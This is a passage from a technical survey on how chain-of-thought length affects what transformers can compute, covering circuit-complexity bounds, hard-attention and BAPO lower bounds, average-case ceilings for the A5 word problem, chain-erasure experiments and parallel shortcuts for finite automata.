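| $T$, for any polynomial $T$ | any circuit with $T$ gates | $T+1$ gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0 | Li and colleagues |

A transformer that generates a logarithmic number of reasoning tokens has the same upper bound, TC0, as one that generates none. Merrill and Sabharwal had placed such chains inside L, but Li and colleagues give a simple argument for the tighter bound. A chain of 20 one-bit tokens has about a million possible contents, and a circuit can test all of them in parallel, which adds only constant depth. For each candidate chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it, and it outputs the answer from the one candidate that passes. With $\log n$ tokens, the number of candidates is a fixed power of $n$, and a larger vocabulary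 only raises the power. Merrill and Sabharwal had looked for a concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic chain would help, and found none.

The theorems are therefore about chains that grow with the input. A model that always writes three sentences before it answers gains no expressive power from them, whatever they contain. For a task about following links, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* extends its impossibility result from direct answers to any constant number of steps. He et al. saw a similar pattern when they gave group word problems to open-weight reasoning models. A chain of bounded length helped these models less and less as the inputs grew.

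### Small transformers trained with and without a chain

Li and colleagues also tested whether trained networks behave as the theorems suggest. They trained small transformers from random weights, separately for each task and input length, on up to a million batches of 64 fresh examples. Every network used 512-entry vectors and eight attention heads, and only the number of layers varied.

The network had to answer at once in the base condition, while in the chain condition it learned to write intermediate results first. Learning from worked steps gives a network more information during training as well as more depth. To separate the two, Li and colleagues added a "hint" condition, in which the network learned to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions but still had to produce everything in one pass.

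In the chain condition, the network received the correct earlier steps, and an example counted as solved only if the network predicted every token of the chain correctly. This score is a lower bound on how often the network would reach the right answer when generating the chain by itself.

| Task | What the network computes | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | the sum of many numbers modulo 7 | shallow networks with hints do well at moderate lengths | better, especially on long inputs |
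| Permutation composition | the result of many rearrangements of five objects | about 20% in most settings, the same as guessing one object in five | solved |
| Iterated squaring | $r^{2^n} \bmod p$ | hard to learn | solved perfectly, even with one layer |
| Circuit value | the output of a circuit described in the input | worse than with a chain, most clearly at low depth | solved once the network has a few layers |

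Modular addition is the control because a TC0 circuit can compute it. On the other three tasks, chain of thought beat both conditions in which the model answered directly, and the gap was largest for shallow networks. Hints helped somewhat but did not close the gap, so the additional training signal does not fully explain the benefit of chain of thought.

These results fit the theory, but iterated squaring is weaker evidence than it seems. The task is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$ each time. Starting from 3 with $p = 11$, the results are 9, 4, 5, 3, and then they repeat. Cryptographers believe that parallel computation can't speed this up if the modulus is a product of two suitable large primes. In the experiment, $p$ was a single prime below 1,000, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not meet the technical conditions. With numbers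 this small, there are only finitely many pairs of starting number $r$ and prime $p$, and the results for each pair eventually cycle, so a TC0 circuit could count the squarings and look up the answer. Since no theorem ruled out a solution in one pass, the networks' difficulty without a chain came from training.

The other two tasks, permutation composition and circuit evaluation, fit the theory better. Permutation composition is the cups puzzle with arbitrary rearrangements. If a constant-depth transformer could evaluate every circuit, TC0 would equal P. Even for these tasks, accuracy at a few input lengths cannot confirm a claim about all lengths.

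### Enough steps and necessary steps

Every construction above proves that a certain number of steps is sufficient, meaning that some transformer can solve the task by writing a chain of that length. Proving that the steps are necessary requires showing that no transformer can solve the task with fewer. An argument that models must reason in text needs a proof of necessity, which these constructions do not provide.

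For the five cups, the upper and lower bounds on chain length are far apart. One token per swap is enough. A table for two swaps at a time has only 12,000 entries, so a somewhat larger network can write every second arrangement and halve the chain. The result in the last row of the table on chain length allows a still shorter chain. A block of $\log_2 n$ swaps can occur in $10^{\log_2 n}$ ways, which is about $n^{3.3}$, so a single TC0 gate can contain a table for the whole block. With vectors of polynomial width, the cups therefore need at most about $n/\log n$ tokens. The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 implies only that the chain must grow faster than $\log n$.

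Lower bounds on running time also give lower bounds on chain length. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bounds imply that a Turing machine can simulate a $T$-token chain in about $n^2 + T^2$ time, so a task that needs time $n^6$ needs a chain of at least about $n^3$ tokens. Such tasks exist, but hardly any useful lower bounds on time are known for natural problems in P. The results for natural problems are conditional. For example, chains of linear length cannot handle every context-free language (those generated by simple grammars with nested phrases) unless a roughly quadratic-time parsing method exists. The best known method takes about as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which is still slower than quadratic.

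### Lower bounds for hard attention

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on chain length without relying on any conjecture. The bounds apply to transformers that use hard attention to a single position and have a fixed number of layers and heads. The vectors can have any width, the feed-forward maps can be arbitrary, and each input length can have its own network.

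The proof for parity extends Hahn's argument for a single pass. For an input of $N$ bits and a chain of $T$ tokens, Hahn's step fixes a small share of the input bits so that each vector the network computes from the input depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with $N$. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads, a chain token can draw on at most $HL$ of these vectors, so fixing another $cHL$ bits fixes the token. Fixing $cHLT$ bits therefore fixes the whole chain and the answer. If $T$ grew more slowly than $N$, most of the input would still be unfixed for large $N$ and would have no effect on the answer. But flipping any one bit changes the parity, so $T$ must grow at least in proportion to $N$.

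The same method gives linear bounds for the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers and for the median of a list. It also separates the regular languages in AC0, which a hard-attention transformer can recognise with no chain, from the rest, which each require a chain of linear length. The five-cups problem belongs to the second group, so in this model the chain can be halved but not shortened to $n/\log n$.

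Amiri and colleagues also trained softmax transformers on these tasks. The transformers computed parity on inputs of up to 500 bits when the chain contained only every second or third running result, but failed when it skipped more. On the median task, some runs failed even when the chain left out only every second number. With a chain based on the fast Fourier transform, the transformers multiplied 8- to 16-bit numbers with more than 99.8% accuracy.

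A bound for hard attention does not automatically apply to real models, which can spread their attention. Parity, multiplication and the median all lie in TC0, and a log-precision softmax transformer can compute parity with no chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues reply that training rarely finds such solutions for long inputs, because the answer is sensitive to too many input bits. They leave open whether sublinear chains could solve these tasks under another formal model of transformers and also be learnable in practice. Their bounds are also worst-case, and they leave average-case bounds to future work.

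No one can yet prove lower bounds much higher than linear. A chain can simulate a Turing machine step by step, so a proof that some task needs $n^2$ tokens would also prove that no Turing machine solves it in fewer than about $n^2$ steps. Amiri and colleagues note that such bounds have been extremely difficult to prove even for NP-complete problems, which almost everyone believes to need far more steps.

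### Lower bounds from limited communication

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which limits how much information can move through the text in one pass. Wherever the text is split in two, the later part can receive a summary of at most $a$ bits from the earlier part, and the model has to prepare this summary without knowing what follows the split. The later part can also fetch up to $b$ individual tokens from the earlier part by attention. Within each part, the model has unlimited computing power. The paper's bounds apply if $a$ and $b$ stay constant as the input grows.

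Majority is the task of deciding whether a list of bits has more ones than zeros. The first part of a long list can have more possible counts of ones than the $2^a$ cases that a summary of $a$ bits can distinguish, so two beginnings with different counts must share a summary. Some continuation makes ones the majority after one beginning but not after the other. Retrieving a few tokens through attention doesn't help if both beginnings contain enough identical tokens for attention to retrieve those. The model then has the same information in both cases, so it generates the same token at each step and eventually the same answer. Each step uses up only a constant number of the shared tokens, so the argument holds until the chain is about as long as the input.

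Tomlinson and colleagues prove similar bounds for two more tasks. One is deciding whether two numbers in a list add up to a target, modulo some number. The other is reachability, which means deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a graph to another. The following table compares their results with those for hard attention, again up to constant factors. $V$ is the number of points in the graph and $E$ is the number of links.

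| Model | Task | Tokens needed, at least | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | parity of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n$ |
| Hard attention | middle digit of a product of $n$-digit numbers | $n$ | $n \log n$ |
| Hard attention | median of $n$ numbers | $n$ | $n$ |
| Hard attention | reachability | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |
| BAPO | majority of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n \log n$ |
| BAPO | two of $n$ numbers that add up to a target | $n$ | $n$ |
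| BAPO | reachability | $E$ | $V^2$ |

The BAPO figures in the last column come from a stricter version of the model, because the original has a loophole. If the chain first copies out the whole input, then one of the two parts contains a complete copy wherever the cut is made. That part has unlimited computing power, so it can solve any problem, even one that no computer program can solve. In the original model, $n+1$ tokens are therefore enough for every yes-or-no problem, and no lower bound above linear is possible.

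Some tasks that are hard in the BAPO model need only short chains. In pointer chasing, the input is a table of $n$ entries, each giving the position of another, and the task is to follow the pointers for a given number of hops. If the number of hops grows with $n$, no BAPO with constant bandwidth can do this in one pass. Writing down the result of each hop is enough, so a hundred hops through a table of 10,000 entries take a hundred tokens.

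### Three models, three sets of hard tasks

BAPO measures communication and ignores depth, which makes tracking the five cups easy. The summary only has to contain the arrangement reached before the cut, and seven bits are enough for 120 arrangements. The part after the cut can then do all the remaining swaps, since their depth isn't counted. Majority is hard for a BAPO but easy for a log-precision transformer, which computes it with one average. Under hard attention, majority needs a chain of linear length. This follows from Amiri and colleagues' general theorem, which applies because fixing a tenth of the bits can never decide majority.

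| Task | Log precision | Hard attention | BAPO with constant bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | no chain | linear | no chain |
| Majority | no chain | linear | linear |
| Five cups | more than logarithmic, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | linear | no chain |
| Reachability | more than logarithmic, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | at least linear | at least linear |

Of these four tasks, only reachability needs a growing chain in all three models. A claim that a task requires reasoning tokens is therefore incomplete without the transformer model it assumes. Which model is closest to a real system is partly an empirical question. Tomlinson and colleagues chose theirs because earlier work had found that language models struggle with tasks that require a lot of communication.

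### What reasoning models spend

Amiri and colleagues gave parity, multiplication and median problems to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, two early reasoning models. Among the reasoning chains that led to correct answers, length grew at least linearly with input size on all three tasks. On parity, DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit of strings 10 to 70 bits long and counted the ones. It multiplied by the school method, in which the number of steps grows quadratically with the number of digits, and its accuracy fell sharply at ten digits. But the researchers prompted the models to work "manually", which encourages long chains whether or not the task needs them.

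Tomlinson and colleagues ran larger tests of the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, using their three tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples per size. The majority examples were as close as possible, so a list of size 101 had either 50 or 51 ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. At size 101, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and on the search for two numbers, an average of more than 80 per input item, yet its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%. On tasks that are easy for a BAPO, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models used far fewer tokens, and the number often levelled off as the inputs grew.

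This agrees with the linear lower bounds, but the number of tokens a model uses is only an upper limit on the number it needs. To estimate the minimum more closely, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On reachability and the search for two numbers, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words brought it close to perfect even at size 101. They infer that the model's internal reasoning is considerably longer than it needs to be. Two hundred words for 101 numbers is still about two words per number, so the reasoning could be shorter by a large constant factor and its required length could still grow linearly.

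## Hard inputs and typical inputs

The 101-bit lists in Tomlinson and colleagues' majority test were as close to a tie as possible. A list with 80 ones would be much easier, since the majority of a random sample of eleven entries would be the right answer about 99 times in 100. The lower bounds on chain length for majority still hold because they concern the hardest inputs of each length, but they don't measure how common those inputs are.

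A problem is worst-case hard for a class of circuits if every circuit family in the class gets some inputs wrong. It is average-case hard if every family gets a substantial share of inputs wrong when they are drawn from a stated distribution. Almost all the theorems about a single forward pass concern worst-case hardness, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be much easier on typical inputs. For example, tracking chess pieces from the starting and ending squares of each move is worst-case hard (if TC0 ≠ NC1) because a legal game can rearrange five pieces for hundreds of moves. People don't play such games, and in an ordinary game of 40 moves a side, each of the 32 pieces moves two or three times on average. To identify the piece on a square, one can look up the last move to that square, then the last earlier move to the square the piece came from, and so on. This usually takes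 only a few lookups to reach the starting position.

### When most inputs give the answer away

Suppose the list of swaps for the five cups also contains resets, which put the cups back in the order ABCDE. Each step is a reset with probability 1/10 and a random swap otherwise. Nothing before the last reset affects the answer. A circuit can therefore use only the last 100 steps, find the last reset among them and combine the swaps after it. This circuit has the same size and depth however long the list is. It can fail only if the last 100 steps contain no reset, which happens with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000.

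If TC0 ≠ NC1, the puzzle with resets is still inherently serial, because lists without resets are valid inputs and on those it is the same as the original puzzle. But the probability that a list of 1,000 steps contains no reset is less than $10^{-45}$. A circuit that reads only the last $K$ steps is right at least $1 - 0.9^K$ of the time, so shallow circuits can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

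He and colleagues prove the same point for the group A5 with a different distribution. In their example, nearly every list has at most three entries that move any cups. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can count how many of these moves have occurred up to each position. It uses the counts to find the first, second and third moves, then looks up their product in a table of $60^3 = 216{,}000$ entries. It may fail on lists with more than three moves, but those make up at most a $2^{-n}$ share of the inputs.

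### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given depth and size reaches on a given distribution of inputs:

$$\mathrm{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \max_{C}\; P\big(C \text{ answers } x \text{ correctly}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$ from the distribution, and the maximum is over all circuits $C$ with TC0 gates, depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$. If the circuits use random bits, the probability is over those too. The definition has to fix $d$ and $s$ first. At any single length, a large enough circuit can store all the answers, so without a limit on size every task would have a ceiling of 1.

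The paper then distinguishes three degrees of seriality:

- A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit family is right on every input. This is the worst-case notion that Li and colleagues use, and it doesn't depend on the distribution.
- A task is *average-case serial* if there is some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every $d$ and $s$, the ceiling is at most $1 - \varepsilon$ once $n$ is large enough.
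- A task is *maximally serial* if the ceiling is the guessing rate plus at most $n^{-k}$, for every $d$, $s$ and $k$, once $n$ is large enough.

The cups problem with resets is inherently serial in the worst case but not on average. A model without a chain of thought could solve almost all typical instances, and the worst-case theorem would still hold.

### Replacing the chain

The main theorem of *Ceiling of a Task* bounds a model's accuracy after what the paper calls erasing its chain. The model reads the question $x$ and writes a chain $c$ as usual. An experimenter then replaces $c$ with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens, random tokens or copies of the question, and the model answers after reading this text instead. The model's accuracy is then at most $\mathrm{ceiling}_n(d,s)$, where $d$ and $s$ depend only on the model and on how the experimenter produces the replacement.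 The theorem holds for every task, input distribution and training method.

The proof uses the fact that the answer no longer depends on the passes that wrote $c$. There may have been thousands of them, but deleting them doesn't change how often the model is right. In the procedure that remains, a shallow circuit writes the replacement text, and one forward pass reads it and produces the answer. If the pass has depth 2,323 and the shallow circuit has depth 10, the whole procedure has depth 2,333, plus a small constant for choosing the output token at random. A circuit can make that choice by comparing a random number with running totals of the token probabilities. The procedure is therefore one of the circuits in the definition of the ceiling, so it can't do better than the best of them.

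The same conclusion holds for any fixed number of passes, because a fixed number of constant-depth circuits run in sequence still has constant depth. The theorem therefore follows almost directly from the definition. Most of the difficulty is in proving that a particular task has a low ceiling.

### Why random inputs from A5 are hard

For the word problem of A5, there is such a proof, and it starts with a way of disguising inputs that Miles and Viola (2014), in *Shielding circuits with groups*, credit to the cryptographer Joe Kilian. Take any list $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ of elements of A5, choose random elements $h_0, \ldots, h_n$, and replace each $g_i$ with

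$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

When one multiplies the new list together, each $h_i$ in the middle meets its own inverse and disappears:

$$\tilde g_1 \tilde g_2 \cdots \tilde g_n = h_0^{-1}\,(g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n)\,h_n.$$

The new list is uniformly random, whatever the original was, but we can use $h_0$ and $h_n$ to recover the original list's product from the new one's. This procedure is called a random self-reduction. It turns even the hardest input into a typical one, so no input can be much harder than a typical input.

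Suppose a shallow circuit solved the word problem of A5 on 90% of random inputs. To solve any particular input, one could disguise it in many independent ways using random group elements, run the circuit on each copy, undo the disguises and take the most common answer. This takes only constant depth, because the copies run in parallel and majority gates can count the answers. Polynomially many copies are enough to bring the chance of error on each input below $60^{-n}$. Since there are only $60^n$ inputs, some choice of the random elements works for all of them, and a circuit can have that choice built in. The result would be a TC0 circuit family that is correct on every input, which exists only if TC0 contains all of NC1.

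Voting can fail if the circuit is right only 5% of the time, because some wrong answer might be more common than the right one. He and colleagues instead use the full distribution of answers. After the disguise is undone, each answer is the true product multiplied by some error. The circuit always receives uniformly random lists, so the 60 possible errors occur with the same frequencies for every original input. The new circuit can include a table of these frequencies and select the candidate product that best fits the observed answers.

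Two candidates could fit equally well only if multiplying every error by some fixed non-identity element $u$ left the table unchanged. Because $h_0$ is random, the table gives equal frequencies to $g$ and $hgh^{-1}$ for every $h$, so multiplying by any $huh^{-1}$ would also leave it unchanged. In A5, the elements $huh^{-1}$ generate the entire group, so all 60 frequencies would be equal and the circuit would be right exactly one time in sixty. If the circuit does better than that by even $n^{-k}$, the method recovers the right answer on every input.

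If TC0 ≠ NC1, random inputs from A5 are maximally serial. The conjecture is about worst-case inputs, and the self-reduction turns it into a result about typical inputs without any further assumption about them. The usual form of the conjecture gives this result for infinitely many input lengths. He et al. assume a slightly stronger form to get it for all sufficiently large lengths.

Miles and Viola proved an equivalent result for a different purpose. They wanted to protect a cryptographic device from an attacker who can measure some function of the signals on its wires, provided a shallow circuit can compute that function. Their method encodes each bit as a list of elements of A5 whose product is the identity for 0 and some other fixed element for 1. If TC0 ≠ NC1, shallow circuits with short outputs can hardly tell a random list with one product from a random list with another. The protection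 against AC0 circuits is unconditional. AC0 circuits also provably can't compute parity correctly on more than slightly over half of inputs, but that limit applies to transformers only under the constant-precision assumption, which leaves them unable even to count.

For log-precision transformers, the result depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. If the two classes were equal, the ceiling for A5 would be 1. He et al. still listed the question as open in September 2026, and other conjectures about hardness have recently been settled, some proved and some refuted. In October, Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long the satisfiability problem takes to solve. VP ≠ VNP was proved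 a month later, as expected, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes separate proofs from the same two companies on a single day.

### Why S5 is slightly easier

Half of the 120 rearrangements in S5 are odd, meaning that they take an odd number of swaps, while A5 has no odd rearrangements. The product of a list from S5 is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd elements, so a TC0 circuit can determine this by counting. That rules out 60 of the 120 possible answers and doubles the chance of guessing correctly, from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

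If TC0 ≠ NC1, no shallow circuit does noticeably better. S5 is therefore average-case serial but not maximally serial. The proof for A5 does not work for S5 because the elements $huh^{-1}$ generate only A5 when $u$ is even, so the error frequencies can be equal across A5 and zero elsewhere. More generally, He and colleagues show that if a shallow circuit can compute a feature that leaves at most $m$ candidate answers, the ceiling on accuracy is at least $1/m$.

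The result extends to the original puzzle with random swaps. A block of random swaps of length proportional to $\log n$ produces a nearly uniform choice among the rearrangements it can reach. A shallow circuit can therefore convert a random list from A5 into a random list of swaps by looking up a random block of swaps for each element. If TC0 ≠ NC1, long lists of random swaps thus also have a ceiling of about 1/60. Turning a tenth of the steps into resets raises the ceiling to 1, although the worst inputs remain just as hard.

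### Erasing the chains of small transformers

He and colleagues tested the theorem on transformers with two, four or eight layers, trained from random weights on uniformly random lists. In the main runs, a four-layer network learned to write the running product after each element and then answer. On A5, its accuracy was 1.000 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these running products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1/60, or about 0.0167. Each evaluation used 10,000 new inputs, so chance typically moves a score by about 0.0013, and the whole range is consistent with guessing.

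A second experiment used reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final answer. Because this reward doesn't directly depend on what the chain contains, a network might learn to write a chain that it doesn't use to compute the answer. The researchers first trained four-layer networks on worked chains at length 32, but stopped while accuracy was well below 1, because when they started from perfect networks, every attempt earned the full reward and nothing changed. After 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning with one of three standard algorithms, the networks' accuracy was between 0.709 and 0.804 with their chains and between 0.014 and 0.019 with the chains erased.

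These numbers match the theorem, but the results for other groups show that the drop after erasure is weak evidence that a task is serial. TC0 circuits can handle two of the groups compared, Z60 and A4 × Z5. The last column shows results for networks that were trained with the correct running product as the target at every position and then had to answer in one pass at length 128.

| Group | Guessing rate | Ceiling for long inputs | With a chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain |
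|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | solved | about 1/60 | solved |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | solved | about 1/60 | about 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | solved | about 1/120 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | solved | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |

Erasing the chain reduced accuracy to the guessing rate on all four groups, including the two whose ceiling is 1. Training does not push a network to learn a second method that works without a chain once it has learned to read its answer off the end of one. Accuracy on parity, which a TC0 circuit can compute, also fell to the guessing rate, from 1.000 to about one half.

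The networks trained without a chain solved Z60 but could only guess on A5, although deeper networks and shorter lists gave better results. He et al. conclude that without its chain a transformer "keeps exactly what one pass can compute", but their own controls contradict this. What one pass can compute is an upper limit on what remains after the chain is erased, and a particular network may keep much less.

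### Tasks without a proved ceiling

The A5 result holds for one distribution, in which every element of the list is uniformly random. Nobody has proved a ceiling below 1 for the mathematics problems, programming tasks or plans that people give to language models. He et al. also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems, and say that the ceiling is unknown for both. The theorem still implies that accuracy without the chain is at most the ceiling on such tasks, but it gives no numerical bound because the ceiling is unknown.

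Measuring models can't fill this gap, because it can only put a lower bound on a ceiling. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems in one pass, the ceiling for circuits of that model's depth and size is at least 30%, and a better model of the same size could raise that bound. But a different network of the same size might also solve the 70% that the model failed, so no number of failures can prove an upper bound.

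An upper limit on accuracy requires a precise distribution of problems at every length, which a fixed benchmark doesn't provide. A fairly small circuit can store the answers to all 500 problems in MATH-500, so the upper limit on that benchmark, taken literally, is 100%. People have in mind some larger source from which the 500 problems came, but no one has defined that source mathematically or specified how it changes as problems get longer.

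The next requirement is a proof that typical problems from this source are hard for shallow circuits. The most direct way would be a shallow procedure that turns random lists from A5 into problems that look like typical ones, so that the answer to the problem reveals the product of the list. If a task has enough symmetry, the proof can also start from the hardness of the task itself. One example is the link-following task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. Its input is a graph made of two separate chains of one-way links, equal in length, and the task is to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. The paper proves a worst-case theorem that if TC0 ≠ NC1, no constant-depth transformer solves every such graph in one pass.

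Here, though, renaming the points at random turns any graph of this kind into a uniformly random one without changing the distance from the given point to the end of its chain. For each distance, then, no graph is much harder than a typical one, so the worst-case theorem implies that shallow circuits must do badly on typical graphs for at least some distances. No one knows how to do the same with a geometry problem or a bug report, and it's unclear what it would mean to turn one into a uniformly random problem with a related answer.

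A partial result would already help. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the problems from some source were disguised random lists from A5, of ever greater length. Even a circuit that solved all the others would have an accuracy of at most about

$$1 - q + \frac{q}{60},$$

which is 0.902 for $q = 0.1$. Merrill and colleagues' examples of short programs and stories about trading coins establish that such problems exist, but nobody has measured how large $q$ is in real code or real planning.

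These routes all assume that TC0 ≠ NC1. Proving a ceiling without any conjecture is much harder, and the results so far concern weaker circuits and far more difficult problems. For example, Lijie Chen proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with gates for AND, OR and counting modulo a fixed number can do only slightly better than a coin toss on some problem in NQP. Like the A5 result, the proof uses a random self-reducible problem that is as hard as anything in NC1. But these circuits have no majority gates. NQP also allows a program to guess a solution and spend more than polynomial time checking it, so it contains problems much harder than anything people expect a language model to solve, even with a chain.

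## Finite input lengths and parallel shortcuts

If TC0 ≠ NC1, shallow circuits can do no better than chance on random lists from A5 once the lists are long enough, but the proof doesn't determine how long that is. Theorists let the input grow without limit, whereas a real model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Whether a model needs reasoning tokens for 50 or 5,000 dependent steps depends on constants that the asymptotic theorems leave out.

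### Storing the answers

A constant-depth circuit can compute any function on inputs of one fixed length by storing every answer in a table. For the word problem of A5, the table for a list of $n$ elements has $60^n$ entries. A large model could hold the 12,960,000 entries needed for four elements, but six elements need about 47 billion entries and ten need about $6 \times 10^{17}$, far more than any model has parameters.

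To exclude such tables, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* measures a network's depth using only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters.

Smaller tables can do the job in several rounds. If a table covers $k$ elements, one round replaces each block of $k$ neighbours with its product, and about $\log_k n$ rounds reduce the whole list to one element. All the blocks can share one table, because a transformer applies the same feed-forward network at every position. For 1,000 elements of A5, the options include these:

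| Elements per block | Rounds | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about $10^{1778}$ |
| 32 | 2 | about $10^{57}$ |
| 10 | 3 | about $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 6 | 4 | about 47 billion |
| 4 | 5 | about 13 million |
| 2 | 10 | 3,600 |

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no method with a fixed number of rounds stays at polynomial size as the list grows. But five rounds with a table of 13 million entries are enough for a list of 1,000 elements, and current models have many more than five layers.

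### Eight swaps in three rounds

The last row of the table is the pairwise method from the first section. Suppose someone makes eight swaps, exchanging the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 5, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 1 and 5. Starting from ABCDE, the order after each swap is BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA, CBEDA, CBEAD, EBCAD, EACBD and DACBE.

The pairwise method treats each block of swaps as an instruction, written as the order the block would produce from ABCDE. For example, the third and fourth swaps together would turn ABCDE into BAEDC, which means that the second cup goes first, the first goes second, the fifth goes third, the fourth stays, and the third goes last.

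| Round | Instructions after the round |
|---|---|
| 1 | BCADE (swaps 1–2), BAEDC (3–4), CBAED (5–6), EDCBA (7–8) |
| 2 | CBEDA (swaps 1–4), DEABC (5–8) |
| 3 | DACBE (all eight) |

In the last round, DEABC acts on CBEDA by taking its fourth, fifth, first, second and third cups, which gives DACBE. Composing eight permutations one after another takes seven steps. The pairwise method also makes seven compositions, but it does them in three rounds, with four at once, then two, then one. It combines the instructions themselves, so it can work on swaps 5 to 8 before the order of the cups after swap 4 is known.

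This method also shows that the circuit bound excludes very little at realistic lengths. Under the assumptions used earlier, one forward pass of an 80-layer model is a circuit of depth 2,323. A circuit of depth 3 can look up the product of two permutations in a table, so depth 2,323 allows 774 rounds, enough for $2^{774}$ permutations, or about $10^{233}$. The depth bound alone therefore can't rule out a correct answer for any list that would fit in the observable universe. The transformer is more limited than a general circuit of this depth because information moves between positions only once per layer, but at one round per layer it could still handle $2^{80}$ permutations. Any limit at realistic lengths has to come from the number of layers each round takes.

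### Which machines have shortcuts

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out which step-by-step procedures a shallow transformer can replace. They consider machines with a finite set $Q$ of states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next input symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

For the cups, the states are the 120 orders and the symbols are the swaps. A network with one layer per symbol could follow the procedure step by step. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks that computes the same states with depth that grows more slowly than the input length $T$. They look for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in $T$, which excludes the giant tables.

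Every such machine provably has a shortcut whose depth is proportional to $\log T$, where $T$ is the input length. Each input symbol defines a function from the state set $Q$ to itself, and the proof composes these functions in pairs. Attention retrieves the functions of neighbouring blocks, and the feed-forward network composes them. The width grows only as the square of the number of states.

Some machines have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with $T$. One example is a dial with twelve marks and a hand that follows two instructions, "step" and "reverse". A step moves the hand one mark in the current direction, and a reverse changes the direction. Order matters, because step, step, reverse leaves the hand two marks from the start, while step, reverse, step returns it to the start. But a network can find the hand's final position with two rounds of counting, however long the input is.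 It first counts the reverses before each step to determine that step's direction, then counts the forward and backward steps and subtracts the second total from the first.

The general result relies on a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks any finite-state machine into a chain of simple parts, each feeding only into later ones. If the machine is solvable, the parts are counters that wrap around, like the dial, and memory units that hold the last value written to them. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and the length of the chain depends only on the number of states. Liu and colleagues conclude that every solvable machine has a constant-depth shortcut.

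Counting has to start with a quantity to which each instruction adds a fixed amount regardless of order, such as the number of reverses. For rearrangements of five cups, counting can find only whether the result is odd or even. The 60 even rearrangements form the group A5, where every quantity of this kind (modulo any number) is zero for every element, so counting can't go any further. By Barrington's theorem, a constant-depth, polynomial-width shortcut for a non-solvable machine would imply TC0 = NC1, at least for log-precision transformers.

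Constant depth is not always shallower than logarithmic depth at the input lengths people use. The theorem for solvable machines allows a depth proportional to $|Q|^2 \log_2 |Q|$, which is about 330 for a machine with ten states, while the pairwise method finishes a million symbols in 20 rounds. Both figures leave out constant factors, and particular machines can need far fewer layers. Parity needs only one, and Liu and colleagues found a two-layer shortcut for a walker on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line is. The shortcut finds the last time the walker was at a wall and counts the moves since then.

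### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction uses different weights for each input length and a simplified transformer without the usual connections around each layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both limitations. Their transformer runs the same block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, followed by nine final layers, and one set of weights recognises a given regular language at every length. If the layers need not repeat,

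$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough. A fixed model can use this formula in reverse. With 32 layers, it guarantees correct answers up to length 64, and with 80 layers up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which one gets by leaving out the rounding.)

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for reachability. Their network first marks which pairs of points have a direct link. It then repeatedly marks any pair $(i, j)$ for which $(i, k)$ and $(k, j)$ are already marked for some point $k$. Each repetition doubles the length of the paths covered, so seven repetitions cover every path of up to 128 links. The procedure takes $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers for $n$ points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about two billion.

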